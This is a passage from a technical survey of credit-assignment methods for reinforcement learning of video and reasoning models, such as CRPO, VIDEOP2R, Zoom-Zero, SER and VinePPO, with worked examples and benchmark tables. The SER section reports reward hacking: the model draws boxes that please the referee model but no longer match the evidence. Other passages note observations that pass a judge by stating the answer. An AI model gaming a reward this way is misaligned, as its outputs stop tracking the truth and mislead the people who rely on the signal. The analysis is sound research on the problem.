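Du and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL with each method, using the same data and shared settings. Their main test, DyBench, has 1,507 pairs of videos that share a question but have different correct answers, and a model must get both right to score. TimeBlind, from another group, also uses matched videos and strict scoring. MVBench is a general video benchmark. The scores are percentages:

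| Training | DyBench pairs, 4B | DyBench pairs, 8B | TimeBlind, 4B | TimeBlind, 8B | MVBench, 4B | MVBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 50.4 | 26.5 | 27.8 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 48.2 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| T-GRPO | 49.8 | 54.5 | 29.0 | 32.5 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| ArrowRL | 47.5 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| CRPO | 54.8 | 58.1 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

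CRPO updates the model on twice as many answers as GRPO, but this explains only part of its lead. With the smaller model, GRPO with twice the rollouts reached 50.2% on DyBench, slightly above T-GRPO but below CRPO's 54.8%. When Du and colleagues stopped the altered answers from updating the model, CRPO fell to 48.8%, so most of the gain came from training on them. Removing the shared bonuses lowered CRPO's score to 51.2%, a surprisingly large drop for terms that barely change the advantages. Some of that drop may be variation between training runs.

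The same may be true of T-GRPO's lead over GRPO. Du and colleagues used all-or-nothing rewards for correctness and format, so the temporal bonus should have nearly cancelled out once the model had learned the format. Their comparison also puts ArrowRL at a disadvantage, because they scored similarity by exact match, which removed the graded signal ArrowRL had used for captions.

CRPO has some advantage on DyBench because many of the benchmark's pairs are a video and its reversal, and CRPO also alters most of its training videos by reversing them. But CRPO also led on pairs made by splicing two events together in opposite orders, a change it never trained on. On those pairs, the smaller CRPO model scored 62.7%, compared with 57.0% for T-GRPO. On questions about the direction of movement, it scored 21.0%, compared with 21.8% for T-GRPO. Mirroring would have changed the answer to only 6.4% of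 the training questions, which may be too few for the model to learn to tell left from right.

### Varying the number of frames

*FrameGRPO* removes frames instead of reordering them. In each group of eight rollouts, two see all 32 sampled frames and the other six see random fractions of them, spread evenly over the video. If either full-view rollout is correct, the method uses ordinary GRPO advantages. If both are wrong, a gate opens and each correct answer from a reduced view gets a bonus of

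$$b_i = 0.2\,\log\frac{1}{\rho_i}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the fraction of frames that rollout saw. An answer based on eight of the 32 frames has $\rho_i = 0.25$, so its bonus is $0.2 \times \log 4 \approx 0.28$. If it is one of three correct answers in the group, its advantage rises from 1.29 to 1.57. The method adds the bonus after normalisation, so it can't cancel.

The gate is meant to detect questions the model gets wrong with the full view, but two rollouts are weak evidence of that. A model that answers correctly half the time with the full view will still fail both attempts in a quarter of groups. The bonus is also largest when the model has seen the least of the video. A correct answer from a single frame gets 0.69, but it is probably a guess, since nobody can count eggs added at three different times from one frame.

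With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FrameGRPO beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.5 points. The largest gain was on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, where accuracy rose from 34.1% to 37.9%. With the older Qwen2-VL-7B, scores improved on six benchmarks but fell on VSI-Bench, from 27.6% to 27.4%.

Repeating the Qwen2.5 experiment with two other random seeds gave average gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points, so the overall improvement looks real. The VSI-Bench gain was less stable, at 3.8, 1.1 and 2.6 points across the three seeds, with GRPO's score ranging from 31.7% to 34.1%. The gain also depended on the size of the bonus, since raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the VSI-Bench score to 34.3%. Using varied frame counts with no bonus gave 34.7%.

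*STRIVE* always gives the model 16 frames but varies which ones it receives, favouring those that match the question. It normalises the rewards across all these selections together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 59.8% over six benchmarks with STRIVE, compared with 59.0% with GRPO.

### Sampling from one view and updating on another

FrameGRPO generates an answer from a reduced view of the video but computes the update as if the model had seen the full view. The ratio in the clipped objective compares the new and old models' probabilities for the answer, both given all 32 frames. It therefore starts at 1 and doesn't correct for the answer having been generated from the reduced view. Suppose the model would write "two eggs" 60% of the time after seeing eight frames but only 10% of the time after seeing all 32. An unbiased estimate for the full view would give that phrase a sixth of its usual weight,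 but FrameGRPO gives it full weight. Correcting a whole answer would mean multiplying such factors over hundreds of tokens, which would make the update extremely noisy. The uncorrected update is closer to imitation, because the model learns to produce from all the frames the text that was successful when generated from fewer.

Whether this helps depends on the text. Every frame in the reduced view is also in the full one, so "the flour goes in at 1:40" remains true when the missing frames are restored, but "only two eggs are visible" may become false. If a rollout includes that second sentence and then guesses "three" because most recipes use three, its correct answer earns a positive advantage, and the update makes the model more likely to report two eggs when the full view shows three. A wrong answer can be more useful, because penalising "I see two, so the answer is two" on the full view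 discourages a real miscount.

Updating on the full view worked better. When *FrameGRPO* instead updated the model on each answer using the view that had produced it, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 32.9% on VSI-Bench and from 54.2% to 50.1% on VideoMMMU, below ordinary GRPO on both. One likely reason is that most updates then trained the model to answer from fewer frames than it would see in the test.

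The mismatch did often make training unstable in *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which generated half of each group of answers from images with added noise and updated the model on the clean images. This happened when the amount of noise was fixed, so they gradually reduced the noise to bring the two kinds of answer closer together. With the total number of rollouts held at 12, their method beat GRPO on all five image benchmarks, for example scoring 53.2% to GRPO's 50.8% on the mathematics test MathVerse.

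*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) keeps that training procedure but adds the noise to the model's internal state at the point where the rollouts branch. Later tokens can then use the undistorted image, whereas noise in the image affects the visual information available to every later token.

### Differences within a group and within an answer

Changing the view makes advantage collapse less common. In experiments, training with FrameGRPO, STRIVE or CRPO produced fewer collapsed groups than training with GRPO. But some of the added differences in reward come from the views themselves. If four rollouts get views that show every egg and four get views that leave one out, the first four will tend to get positive advantages even if the reasoning in all eight is equally good.

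The gains on paired videos suggest that training on altered videos also reduces shortcuts, most clearly for CRPO. The larger CRPO model still failed 42% of DyBench pairs, so the training does not eliminate them.

None of these comparisons divides credit within an answer. In the example above, CRPO would give the same −0.98 to the sentence that correctly places the flour at 1:40 and to the later sentence in the same rollout that miscounts the eggs. Reversing the video can show that the final answer doesn't depend on the order of events, but not whether the model misread the frames or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

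## Separate rewards for what the model sees and what it concludes

A model can get a video question wrong by misreading the frames or by drawing the wrong conclusion from them. One way to assign credit separately for these two steps is to prompt the model to write a description of the relevant events, then its reasoning, then its answer, each between its own pair of tags. A simple program can locate each part, so training can give each one its own reward and advantage. The harder problem is finding a reward for the description, because video datasets usually include correct answers but not correct descriptions.

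### Judging the observation by its text

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEOP2R*, use a format with an observation, thinking and an answer, and treat the thinking and answer as one segment. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 162,000 examples that a larger Qwen model had written, to teach it the format, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per question.

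The thinking and answer receive the usual reward for a correct answer. For the observation, Jiang and colleagues use another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge. They give it the question, the correct answer and the observation, but not the video, and prompt it to decide whether the answer can "be deduced from" the observation. The observation receives 1 if it can and 0 otherwise. Each segment can also receive 1 for correct formatting and 0.2 for keeping to a target length, which is 128 to 320 tokens for the observation.

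Their algorithm, PA-GRPO (process-aware GRPO), normalises the two sets of rewards separately. With $P$ for perception (the observation) and $R$ for reasoning (the thinking and answer), the advantages of rollout $i$ are

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{R_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(R_{1,k}, \dots, R_{G,k})}{\mathrm{std}(R_{1,k}, \dots, R_{G,k})}, \qquad k \in \{P, R\}$$

The observation's tokens get $A_{i,P}$ and all the later tokens get $A_{i,R}$.

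Take the question about the eggs again, with three correct answers in a group of eight, and ignore the format and length rewards. Suppose the judge accepts three of the observations, though not all from the rollouts with correct answers. Accepted observations and correct answers then get +1.29, while rejected observations and wrong answers get −0.77:

| What happened in the rollout | Answer | Observation | Thinking and answer |
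|---|---|---|---|
| Saw everything and counted correctly | three | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Saw everything, but also counted the egg before the flour | four | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Missed an egg, then guessed from habit | three | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Missed an egg, then reasoned correctly (four rollouts) | two | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Mistook the sugar for the flour and missed an egg | three | +1.29 | +1.29 |

PA-GRPO clearly helps when the model sees everything but counts one egg too many, since ordinary GRPO would have penalised an accurate observation. It helps less when the model misses an egg and then reasons correctly. The thinking still gets −0.77 for the earlier mistake, and the sentence placing the flour at 1:40 is penalised along with the miscount next to it. Mistaking the sugar for the flour isn't penalised at all, because the answer follows from the false statement "Three eggs follow the flour"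 and the judge can't check the video.

Separating the rewards also affects each segment differently. The model finishes its observation before it starts thinking, so the thinking can't change the judge's verdict on the observation. Keeping that verdict out of the thinking's advantage removes noise without changing the average direction of the update. But the observation does affect the answer, and PA-GRPO gives it no credit for that. For the observation, it replaces the answer's reward, which is noisy but right on average, with the judge's verdict, which may be wrong in the same way every time.

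### How much the separation adds

Over seven video benchmarks, the untrained Qwen model averaged 52.9%, Video-R1 56.8% and VIDEOP2R 58.7%. The comparison with Video-R1 involves several changes at once, including different fine-tuning data. When Jiang and colleagues applied Video-R1's algorithm to a model fine-tuned on their own data, it averaged 57.0%. Their other experiments come closer to isolating the credit scheme:

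| Training | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the answer's rewards | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then both sets of rewards on every token | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then each set of rewards on its own segment | 58.7 |

VIDEOP2R beat ordinary GRPO by 2.3 points, but the GRPO version also lacked the judge. The versions in the last two rows use the same rewards and differ only in which tokens receive them, so the separation accounts for 1.3 points. Its largest gain was on MVBench, from 65.0% to 68.1%, while VSI-Bench, the spatial test, fell from 37.1% to 36.8%.

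That is a modest effect, and the quality of the judge matters about as much. With the small Llama 3.1-8B as the judge, training with separate rewards averaged 57.4%, no better than training with unseparated rewards and Claude as the judge. The Llama judge agreed with human labels on 82% of 200 samples, compared with 95% for Claude. Checking the answer is also still necessary, since training without the reasoning reward gave 55.3%, slightly below fine-tuning alone.

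A second reward makes advantage collapse less common, because observations can differ in quality even when all eight answers are correct. In the experiments, fewer questions in each batch lost their signal than under GRPO. Judging text takes little compute compared with processing video, and 1,000 steps took 18 hours instead of 16.5.

Jiang and colleagues also credit the separate rewards with keeping the thinking consistent with the answer. The two disagreed in 7.5% of VIDEOP2R's multiple-choice responses and 21.5% of Video-R1's. But PA-GRPO gives the thinking and the answer the same advantage, so it doesn't directly penalise disagreement between them. The rate was also only 1.5% before reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO from the same starting point.

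### When the observation contains the answer

An observation can pass a text-only test by including the answer. In one VIDEOP2R example, the question is how many books are left in the main compartment of a backpack, and the observation mentions "two books visible in the main compartment", so no reasoning is needed to answer it.

Jiang and colleagues gave the original Qwen model the questions and VIDEOP2R's observations, but no video. It averaged 55.5%, compared with 52.9% when it was given the video. It scored 48.6% with observations it had written itself and 35.1% with the questions alone. The researchers conclude that VIDEOP2R's observations hold enough information to reason from. The observations do help, but an observation that contained only VIDEOP2R's answer would help too, since VIDEOP2R is right 58.7% of the time. The minimum length discourages observations that give only an answer,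 but no part of the reward discourages including the answer in a longer observation.

For some questions, the observation is unavoidably also the answer. For example, if the question is what someone is wearing on their hand, "a gold ring" is both. The two rewards then measure nearly the same thing, so separating them gains little.

In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the test somewhat harder for images. They use a 14-billion-parameter text model that has to work out the answer from the descriptions alone, whereas a judge that knows the correct answer might reason backwards from it. They also penalise descriptions that exceed a token limit, for example 800, but neither measure stops a description from including the answer.

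In a check of 979 descriptions, the text model's result matched the majority view of three annotators 86.3% of the time. It was more often too strict than too lenient, although it passed 13% of the descriptions that the annotators found insufficient. But the annotators worked from the question, the description and the correct answer, and judged whether the description was sufficient, so they could accept a false one.

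*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model take this test itself, answering a second time from its own description without the image. This avoids running another model, though in one comparison training took 13 hours instead of 10.5. But a model that guesses from habit will probably make the same guess the second time, so even an empty description can earn the reward. The credit also seems to go to the wrong tokens. In the paper's equations, the advantage for the description applies to the tokens of the second answer, which the model writes after the description is complete.

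### Checking the frames that an answer cites

A reward based on the video is harder to earn with words alone. *Zoom-Zero* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to end its output with the time intervals that support its answer. The model receives one reward for the answer and another equal to the intersection over union (IoU) of the cited and labelled intervals, which is the length of their overlap divided by the total length they cover together. The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the intervals don't overlap.

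GRPO would normally add these rewards together. Shen and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of five responses:

| Response | IoU | Answer reward | Advantage for IoU | Advantage for answer | Advantage for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1 | −1.40 | +0.82 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.44 | −1.22 | −1.54 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.07 | +0.82 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | +1.55 | −1.22 | −0.58 |
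| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.66 | +0.82 | +0.70 |

Response 1 cites entirely the wrong part of the video but answers correctly, so when the rewards are summed, every token gets +0.06, including the wrong times. Response 4 cites the most accurate interval but answers incorrectly, so the tokens for that interval get −0.58. Training on the sum therefore teaches the model to prefer the worst citation in the group to the best one.

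The fix is to normalise each reward separately and apply the IoU advantage only to the tokens of the cited intervals. With just these two rewards, the interval in response 1 would get an advantage of −1.40 and the one in response 4 would get +1.55. The rest of each response would get the advantage from the answer reward, which is +0.82 for response 1 and −1.22 for response 4.

The full method adds a zoom reward. The model answers the question again from only the cited frames, which it now receives in more detail because there are fewer of them. A correct second answer earns 1. If $A^{\text{fmt}}$ is the advantage for correct formatting, the tokens of rollout $i$ get

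$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_i^{\text{fmt}} + A_i^{\text{zoom}} + A_i^{\text{IoU}}\big) & \text{in the cited intervals} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{3}\big(A_i^{\text{fmt}} + A_i^{\text{zoom}} + A_i^{\text{answer}}\big) & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Suppose all five responses are correctly formatted, and only the intervals from responses 3 and 4 lead to a correct second answer. The zoom advantage is then +1.22 for those two and −0.82 for the others. The interval tokens get +0.92 in response 4 and −0.74 in response 1. The remaining tokens in both responses get zero because the zoom reward cancels the answer reward. Response 1 is no longer rewarded for its lucky answer, and response 4 is no longer penalised for a mistake it corrected after a closer look.

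The IoU advantage still doesn't credit the reasoning that locates the evidence. It applies only to the final list of time intervals, but the model has usually found the right moment before writing that list, while reasoning about when things happen.

Shen and colleagues tested the token-level credit and the zoom reward separately. NExT-GQA and ReXTime are benchmarks that score both answers and intervals:

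| Training | NExT-GQA accuracy | NExT-GQA IoU | ReXTime accuracy | ReXTime IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with summed rewards | 69.6 | 35.3 | 58.3 | 39.2 |
| With token-level credit | 69.9 | 36.9 | 59.8 | 41.5 |
| With the zoom reward | 70.4 | 36.3 | 60.2 | 40.9 |
| With both | 70.7 | 37.6 | 62.0 | 43.2 |

Token-level credit helped by similar amounts with and without the zoom reward, which is more convincing than a single comparison. It mainly improved the intervals, as its design would suggest. The second look made each training step take 15% longer. Finding evidence in long videos remained very difficult. On CG-Bench, where videos average 27 minutes and the relevant clip usually takes up at most 1% of the video, average IoU rose from 2.5% for the untrained model to only 6.7%.

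### Claims of what, where and when

The IoU reward needs videos in which someone has marked the relevant interval. *SER* (Semantic Evidence Reward; Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training on ordinary questions and answers. As it reasons, the model makes claims that each consist of an object's name, a box around the object and a time. A separate vision-language model judges each claim using the sampled frame closest to the stated time with the box drawn on it, a crop of the box, the question, the reference answer and the reasoning model's full response.

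The referee gives the claim one score for relevance, $r$, and another for how well the box fits the object, $\ell$. Both lie between 0 and 1. The claim's reward is

$$R = r\,\ell\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau - t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the claimed time, $t$ is the time of the closest sampled frame, and $\sigma$ is two seconds. Multiplying the scores means that a perfect box around an irrelevant object earns nothing. If the model claims an egg at 2:05, the closest frame is from 2:04, and the referee gives 1 for relevance and 0.5 for the box, the claim earns $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.44$. A response earns the average over its first three valid claims.

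The time factor does little to penalize a wrong moment, because it measures the distance to the closest sampled frame, whether or not that frame is relevant. With frames two seconds apart, it can never reduce the reward by more than 12%. Rejecting a wrong moment therefore depends almost entirely on the relevance score, which comes from a single frame. One frame can show an egg over the bowl, but not that the flour is already in or that this is the third egg.

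On V-STAR, a benchmark that tests what, when and where, SER raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22.4% to 49.6%. Open-o3-Video, an earlier model trained to cite evidence, scored 46.6%. Training on answers and format alone reached 43.3%, so most of the gain over Qwen came without the referee. Adding the referee's scores raised answer accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.6%. Its main effect was on the boxes, whose IoU on the first of the benchmark's two question chains rose from 12.4% to 30.7%.

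The model can also learn to exploit the referee's reward. When Xia and colleagues doubled the weight of that reward from 0.5 to 1, with the answer reward weighted at 1, the IoU of the boxes fell from 18.5% to 0.5%. They attribute this to reward hacking, with the model drawing boxes that earned a high reward from the referee but no longer matched the evidence. Weighting the answer reward at 2 and the referee's at 0.5 worked best.

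In a check of 750 samples, the referee's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71, while IoU correlated at only 0.17. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that IoU is a poor measure of whether a box contains good evidence. If they are right, the gain in IoU on V-STAR is also a poor measure of how much SER improved the evidence.

SER adds the referee's reward to the others and gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it has the problem that Zoom-Zero's five responses illustrate.

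*Reasoning as Intersection* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a frame-consensus reward that needs neither labels nor a referee. It gives more weight to frames that follow a scene change or resemble the question, and rewards a response when the model's internal state while writing it is most similar to the features of those frames. If all frames have equal weight, the reward is constant and has no effect. That change lowered scores on four of six benchmarks, from 50.5% to 47.3% on VideoMMMU for example, but slightly raised the other two. The researchers acknowledge that the weights only estimate where the evidence is.

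### Errors that don't belong to one segment

All these methods assume that a mistake can be located in the text, but some mistakes can't. In one of VIDEOP2R's failures, the model is asked how many chairs are in a room, and the sampled frames show only one of the two. The model's observation can accurately describe every frame it received and still fail the judge's test. Jiang and colleagues suggest sampling more frames or choosing them adaptively. This would address the missing frames, which reassigning credit can't do.

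Sometimes the format causes the error. Questions about a room's layout may need a longer description than the target length allows, and VIDEOP2R tended to drop or confuse the later objects. Removing the length reward raised its VSI-Bench score from 36.8% to 40.0%, although the average over all seven benchmarks fell by a point.

Looking also involves reasoning. The model has to decide what to look for, given the question, before it can describe anything useful, and what it finds may require another look. A format with one observation at the start doesn't allow this, so Wang and colleagues let descriptions and reasoning alternate. Their text model still gives a single judgment on all the descriptions together, so one bad description counts against the good ones.

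A pass adds to the response's total reward, whether or not the final answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, the verdict also adjusts the penalty on the descriptions. If $A$ is the response's negative advantage, the description tokens get

$$A_{\text{description}} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha_{\text{protect}})\,A & \text{if the descriptions pass} \\ (1+\alpha_{\text{punish}})\,A & \text{if they fail} \end{cases}$$

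The reasoning tokens get $A$ in both cases. Failed descriptions are therefore penalized more, but the reasoning based on them is still penalized. When the answer is correct, all tokens again get the same advantage, so a lucky guess can still reinforce a bad description.

Compared with adding the two rewards, the adjustment raised scores on three tests of fine visual detail by 1.7 to 3.5 points. On the three reasoning benchmarks, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +0.8 points. The researchers aimed to improve perception without harming reasoning, and the results support that more than they support a claim that both improved.

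A similar problem arises in *Separate First, Fuse Later* (2026), which has a model reason about sound and images separately before combining them. Its process reward checks that the response follows this structure and names the correct source of evidence, but not whether the model perceived the sound and images correctly.

Finally, some of what a model sees is hard to put into words. Wang and colleagues concede this for mazes, but argue that step-by-step reasoning has to turn the relevant features into separate facts anyway. In *ChronoVision*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) disagree about things like rotation, and reward the model's internal state instead of its text. Their model has to put six shuffled images in order. For each sentence of its reasoning, an added network uses the model's internal state to predict image features, and the reward is higher the more closely these match one of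 the six images. Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 71.0%. But a match with any of the six images counts, so the model can earn the reward even when the predicted features match the wrong image.

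## Scoring a step by sampling new continuations from it

A trainer can test whether a step helped, without a judge or labels, by having the model finish its answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If more attempts succeed from the later point, the step helped.

For each point, the trainer feeds the model the question, the video and the text so far, then samples $M$ new endings, or continuations. The share that the verifier accepts estimates the value of that point:

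$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} R(\eta_m)$$

where $\eta_m$ is one continuation. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, used these estimates to train language models on mathematics, with the advantage

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The reward $r$ is zero until the answer is complete, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, so the credit for a step is the change in value across it. All the tokens in the step share that credit. (Feeding the text back may not restore exactly the state the model was in, as Zhang points out.)

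Take the rollout that places the flour correctly but misses an egg, and suppose four continuations from each point give these values:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the flour at 1:40 | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Counts two eggs after it, missing one | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| States that the egg before the flour doesn't count | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answers "two" | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

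GRPO gave every token here −0.77. Sampling continuations instead gives the flour sentence positive credit and the miscount most of the negative credit. A quarter of continuations still succeed after the miscount because the model sometimes checks its count again. The final answer removes that remaining chance of success, so it also gets negative credit. The credits add up to −0.50, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value.

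The credit depends on how a step affects the answer, not on whether the step is true. In the rollout that mistakes the sugar for the flour, the value might fall from 0.50 to 0.25, because a careful count from there gives four eggs. When the model then misses an egg and counts three, the value rises to 1, so the second mistake gets a credit of +0.75. When frames are missing, an accurate report of the two visible eggs still gets negative credit, because it makes a lucky guess of "three" less likely.

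### How noisy the values are

If the true value of a point is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

With four continuations and $p$ near 0.5, the standard error is 0.25, as large as the credit for the flour sentence. The credit is a difference between two such estimates, so it is noisier still. Even if the sentence really raises the value from 0.50 to 0.75, sampling four continuations on each side will give it zero credit 22% of the time and negative credit 13% of the time. It takes 28 continuations on each side for the expected difference to be two standard errors from zero. With four on each side, a filler sentence that leaves the value at 0.5 will get a nonzero credit 73% of the time, although its true credit is zero.

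These errors average out over many rollouts, and Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the policy gradient is unbiased for any $M \geq 1$. But the outcome reward with a suitable baseline also gives an unbiased gradient, so sampling continuations is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance. For the filler sentence, the outcome reward minus a baseline of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, while the estimated credit has a variance of $0.5/M$. The estimated credit therefore has twice the variance of the outcome reward with one continuation per point, the same variance with two, and half the variance with four.

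The benefit is much larger once the result is settled. If every continuation succeeds, or every one fails, the value estimates stop changing and the remaining steps get zero credit, whereas GRPO keeps reinforcing or penalising them. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in mathematical answers hardly changed the value. In one problem, the model had to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$. It tried to find $f(4)$ instead of the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. That step got a credit of −0.6, and every later step got zero.

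In another of their examples, two routine steps in adding fractions got −0.3 and +0.4, although neither was wrong or especially insightful. If the estimate between the two steps happened to be too low, it would produce this pattern, because the same estimate is the end value for the first step and the starting value for the second.

### Sampled values against a trained value network

VinePPO changes only how PPO computes its advantages, so comparing the two isolates the effect of better value estimates. Kazemnejad and colleagues took the average return of 256 continuations from each point as its true value and checked both methods against it. For most of training, PPO's value network picked the best of five possible next steps at a rate close to chance. Its errors also grew as the reasoning went on, while those of VinePPO's sampled estimates shrank.

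With nine continuations per point, 70% to 90% of the sampled estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value, compared with at most about 65% of the network's estimates. When the true value is 0.5, nine continuations can't produce an estimate that close, since the nearest possible results are 0.44 and 0.56. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from points where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

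On the MATH dataset, sampling the continuations lengthened the average training step from 80 to 380 seconds for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 312 to 583 seconds for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one. Raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened the overall time to reach it.

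VinePPO also beat GRPO with both models and on both datasets in the study. Both methods trained on the same number of answers, but VinePPO used extra computation to sample continuations, and GRPO got no additional computation to match. The answers were also short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

### Choosing where to measure

VinePPO divides an answer at line breaks and punctuation. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead places the boundaries according to the probability the model gave each token. If every token in a stretch of text had a probability close to 1, the value can hardly change across it, and measuring it at both ends wastes continuations. The main version of SPO ends a segment after every five low-probability tokens. A mask removes all other tokens from the update, so only the low-probability ones receive the segment's credit.

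On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% when trained with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. Much of that gap comes from the mask. Adding the mask to ordinary GRPO, which needs no continuations, raised accuracy to 53.6%. SPO without the mask scored 55.0%. The continuations therefore added 9.3 points without the mask, but only 3.1 points with it.

Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, while ending one after every 100 was much worse. This suggests that segments can be much longer than a single token and still provide most of the benefit, at least on short answers.

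### Trees that reuse the continuations

VinePPO discards its continuations after counting how many were correct. For long answers, Guo and colleagues arrange the sampling as a tree so that every continuation can also serve as training data. The model writes six opening segments, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete answers to one question. A segment's value is the average reward of the complete answers that contain it. Its advantage is that value minus the average value of the other segments that continue the same text.

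The estimates are best near the root because a first-layer value is based on 36 answers, a second-layer value on six, and a last-layer value on a single outcome. In the GSM8K experiment, the first two layers were each 30 tokens long, so all tokens after the first 60 shared one outcome-based advantage.

Guo and colleagues tested the tree on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning. The scores are percentages on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for different limits on the model's context:

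| Context limit in the test | Untrained | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4K tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32K tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit grows. Training with the tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens, which is also Guo and colleagues' explanation. It helped little on problems the model couldn't already solve given enough tokens.

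A tree-based method must also choose where to branch. TreeRL, an earlier method, branches at tokens where the model is uncertain. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) argues that uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because the model may be uncertain between wordings that earn the same reward. For example, the egg count depends on whether the model takes the white powder for flour or sugar, but not on whether it writes "at 1:40" or "around 1:40".

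*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses the outcomes seen so far to choose where to expand its tree. In deterministic tasks, it credits a prefix using the best of its branches instead of their average. This helps when most continuations of a good prefix fail, but it may favour guessing. If each of four continuations has a 25% chance of success, the best of them succeeds 68% of the time.

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, avoid extra sampling altogether. Their method, TEMPO, builds the same tree from an ordinary GRPO group that Sullivan and Koller use in their analysis. With $V(s)$ for the average reward of the answers that share the opening $s$, the advantage is

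$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf r) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf r)}$$

The first part is GRPO's usual advantage. The second is zero except at tokens where answers diverge. In the earlier example, four egg answers share an opening and two of them are correct. Suppose the miscounting answer is the first to diverge from the other three. The token where it diverges gets −1.81, and nearly all its other tokens keep −0.77. The token that gets −1.81 may be a harmless choice of words, well before the miscount.

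The corrections along any one answer add up to $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf r)$ before the division, which is the amount GRPO already gives to each token. This is a very small change for an answer of several hundred tokens, yet the reported gains are large. With groups of six, accuracy on MATH rose from 82.4% to 87.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 87.6% to 91.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on the smaller model, with groups of three to nine, the gain was only 0.5 to 2 points. Tran and colleagues also found that TEMPO behaves like GRPO when the answers hardly branch, as is likely for most of a long answer.

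### Restarting from inside a failed answer

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, train directly on continuations without estimating a value for every step. They take one failed answer, return to a point inside it and sample four continuations. They score the four against one another with GRPO's formula and leave the text they share out of the update. If the model restarts after placing the flour and only one of the four continuations counts three eggs, that continuation gets +1.73, the other three get −0.58 each, and the flour sentence gets no score.

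Researchers have tested two ways to choose the restarting point. RRPO (Random-Reset Policy Optimization) picks a step at random. SRPO (Self-Reset Policy Optimization) prompts the model to find the first wrong step in its own answer and restarts just before it.

A theorem about an idealised algorithm supports the targeted version. Let $p$ be the share of visited states where some other action would raise the expected reward by at least a set amount. Sampling only from those states multiplies the number of samples the theorem requires by $p^2$. If one state in ten qualifies, a hundredth of the samples are needed, and the guaranteed improvement per update is five times as large. But the theorem covers a single update and assumes that such states can be recognised perfectly.

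The model often chooses to restart too late. Samanta and colleagues compared SRPO's choices on coding problems with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that in about half of the restarts, the shared text already contained the error. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the shared text had no error.

The main comparison used two models trained on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with about eight rollouts per question, and tested on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with the 14-billion-parameter model and on six with the 7-billion one, while random resets did about as well as GRPO. None of the methods improved the larger model on the olympiad benchmark, where it scored 26.0% before training and 25.5% after SRPO. The large gains were on other subjects, such as physics, where SRPO scored 45.5% and GRPO 26.9%,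 with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across SRPO's three runs. Because the model's olympiad score didn't improve, it is hard to attribute those gains to better credit assignment for mathematical steps.

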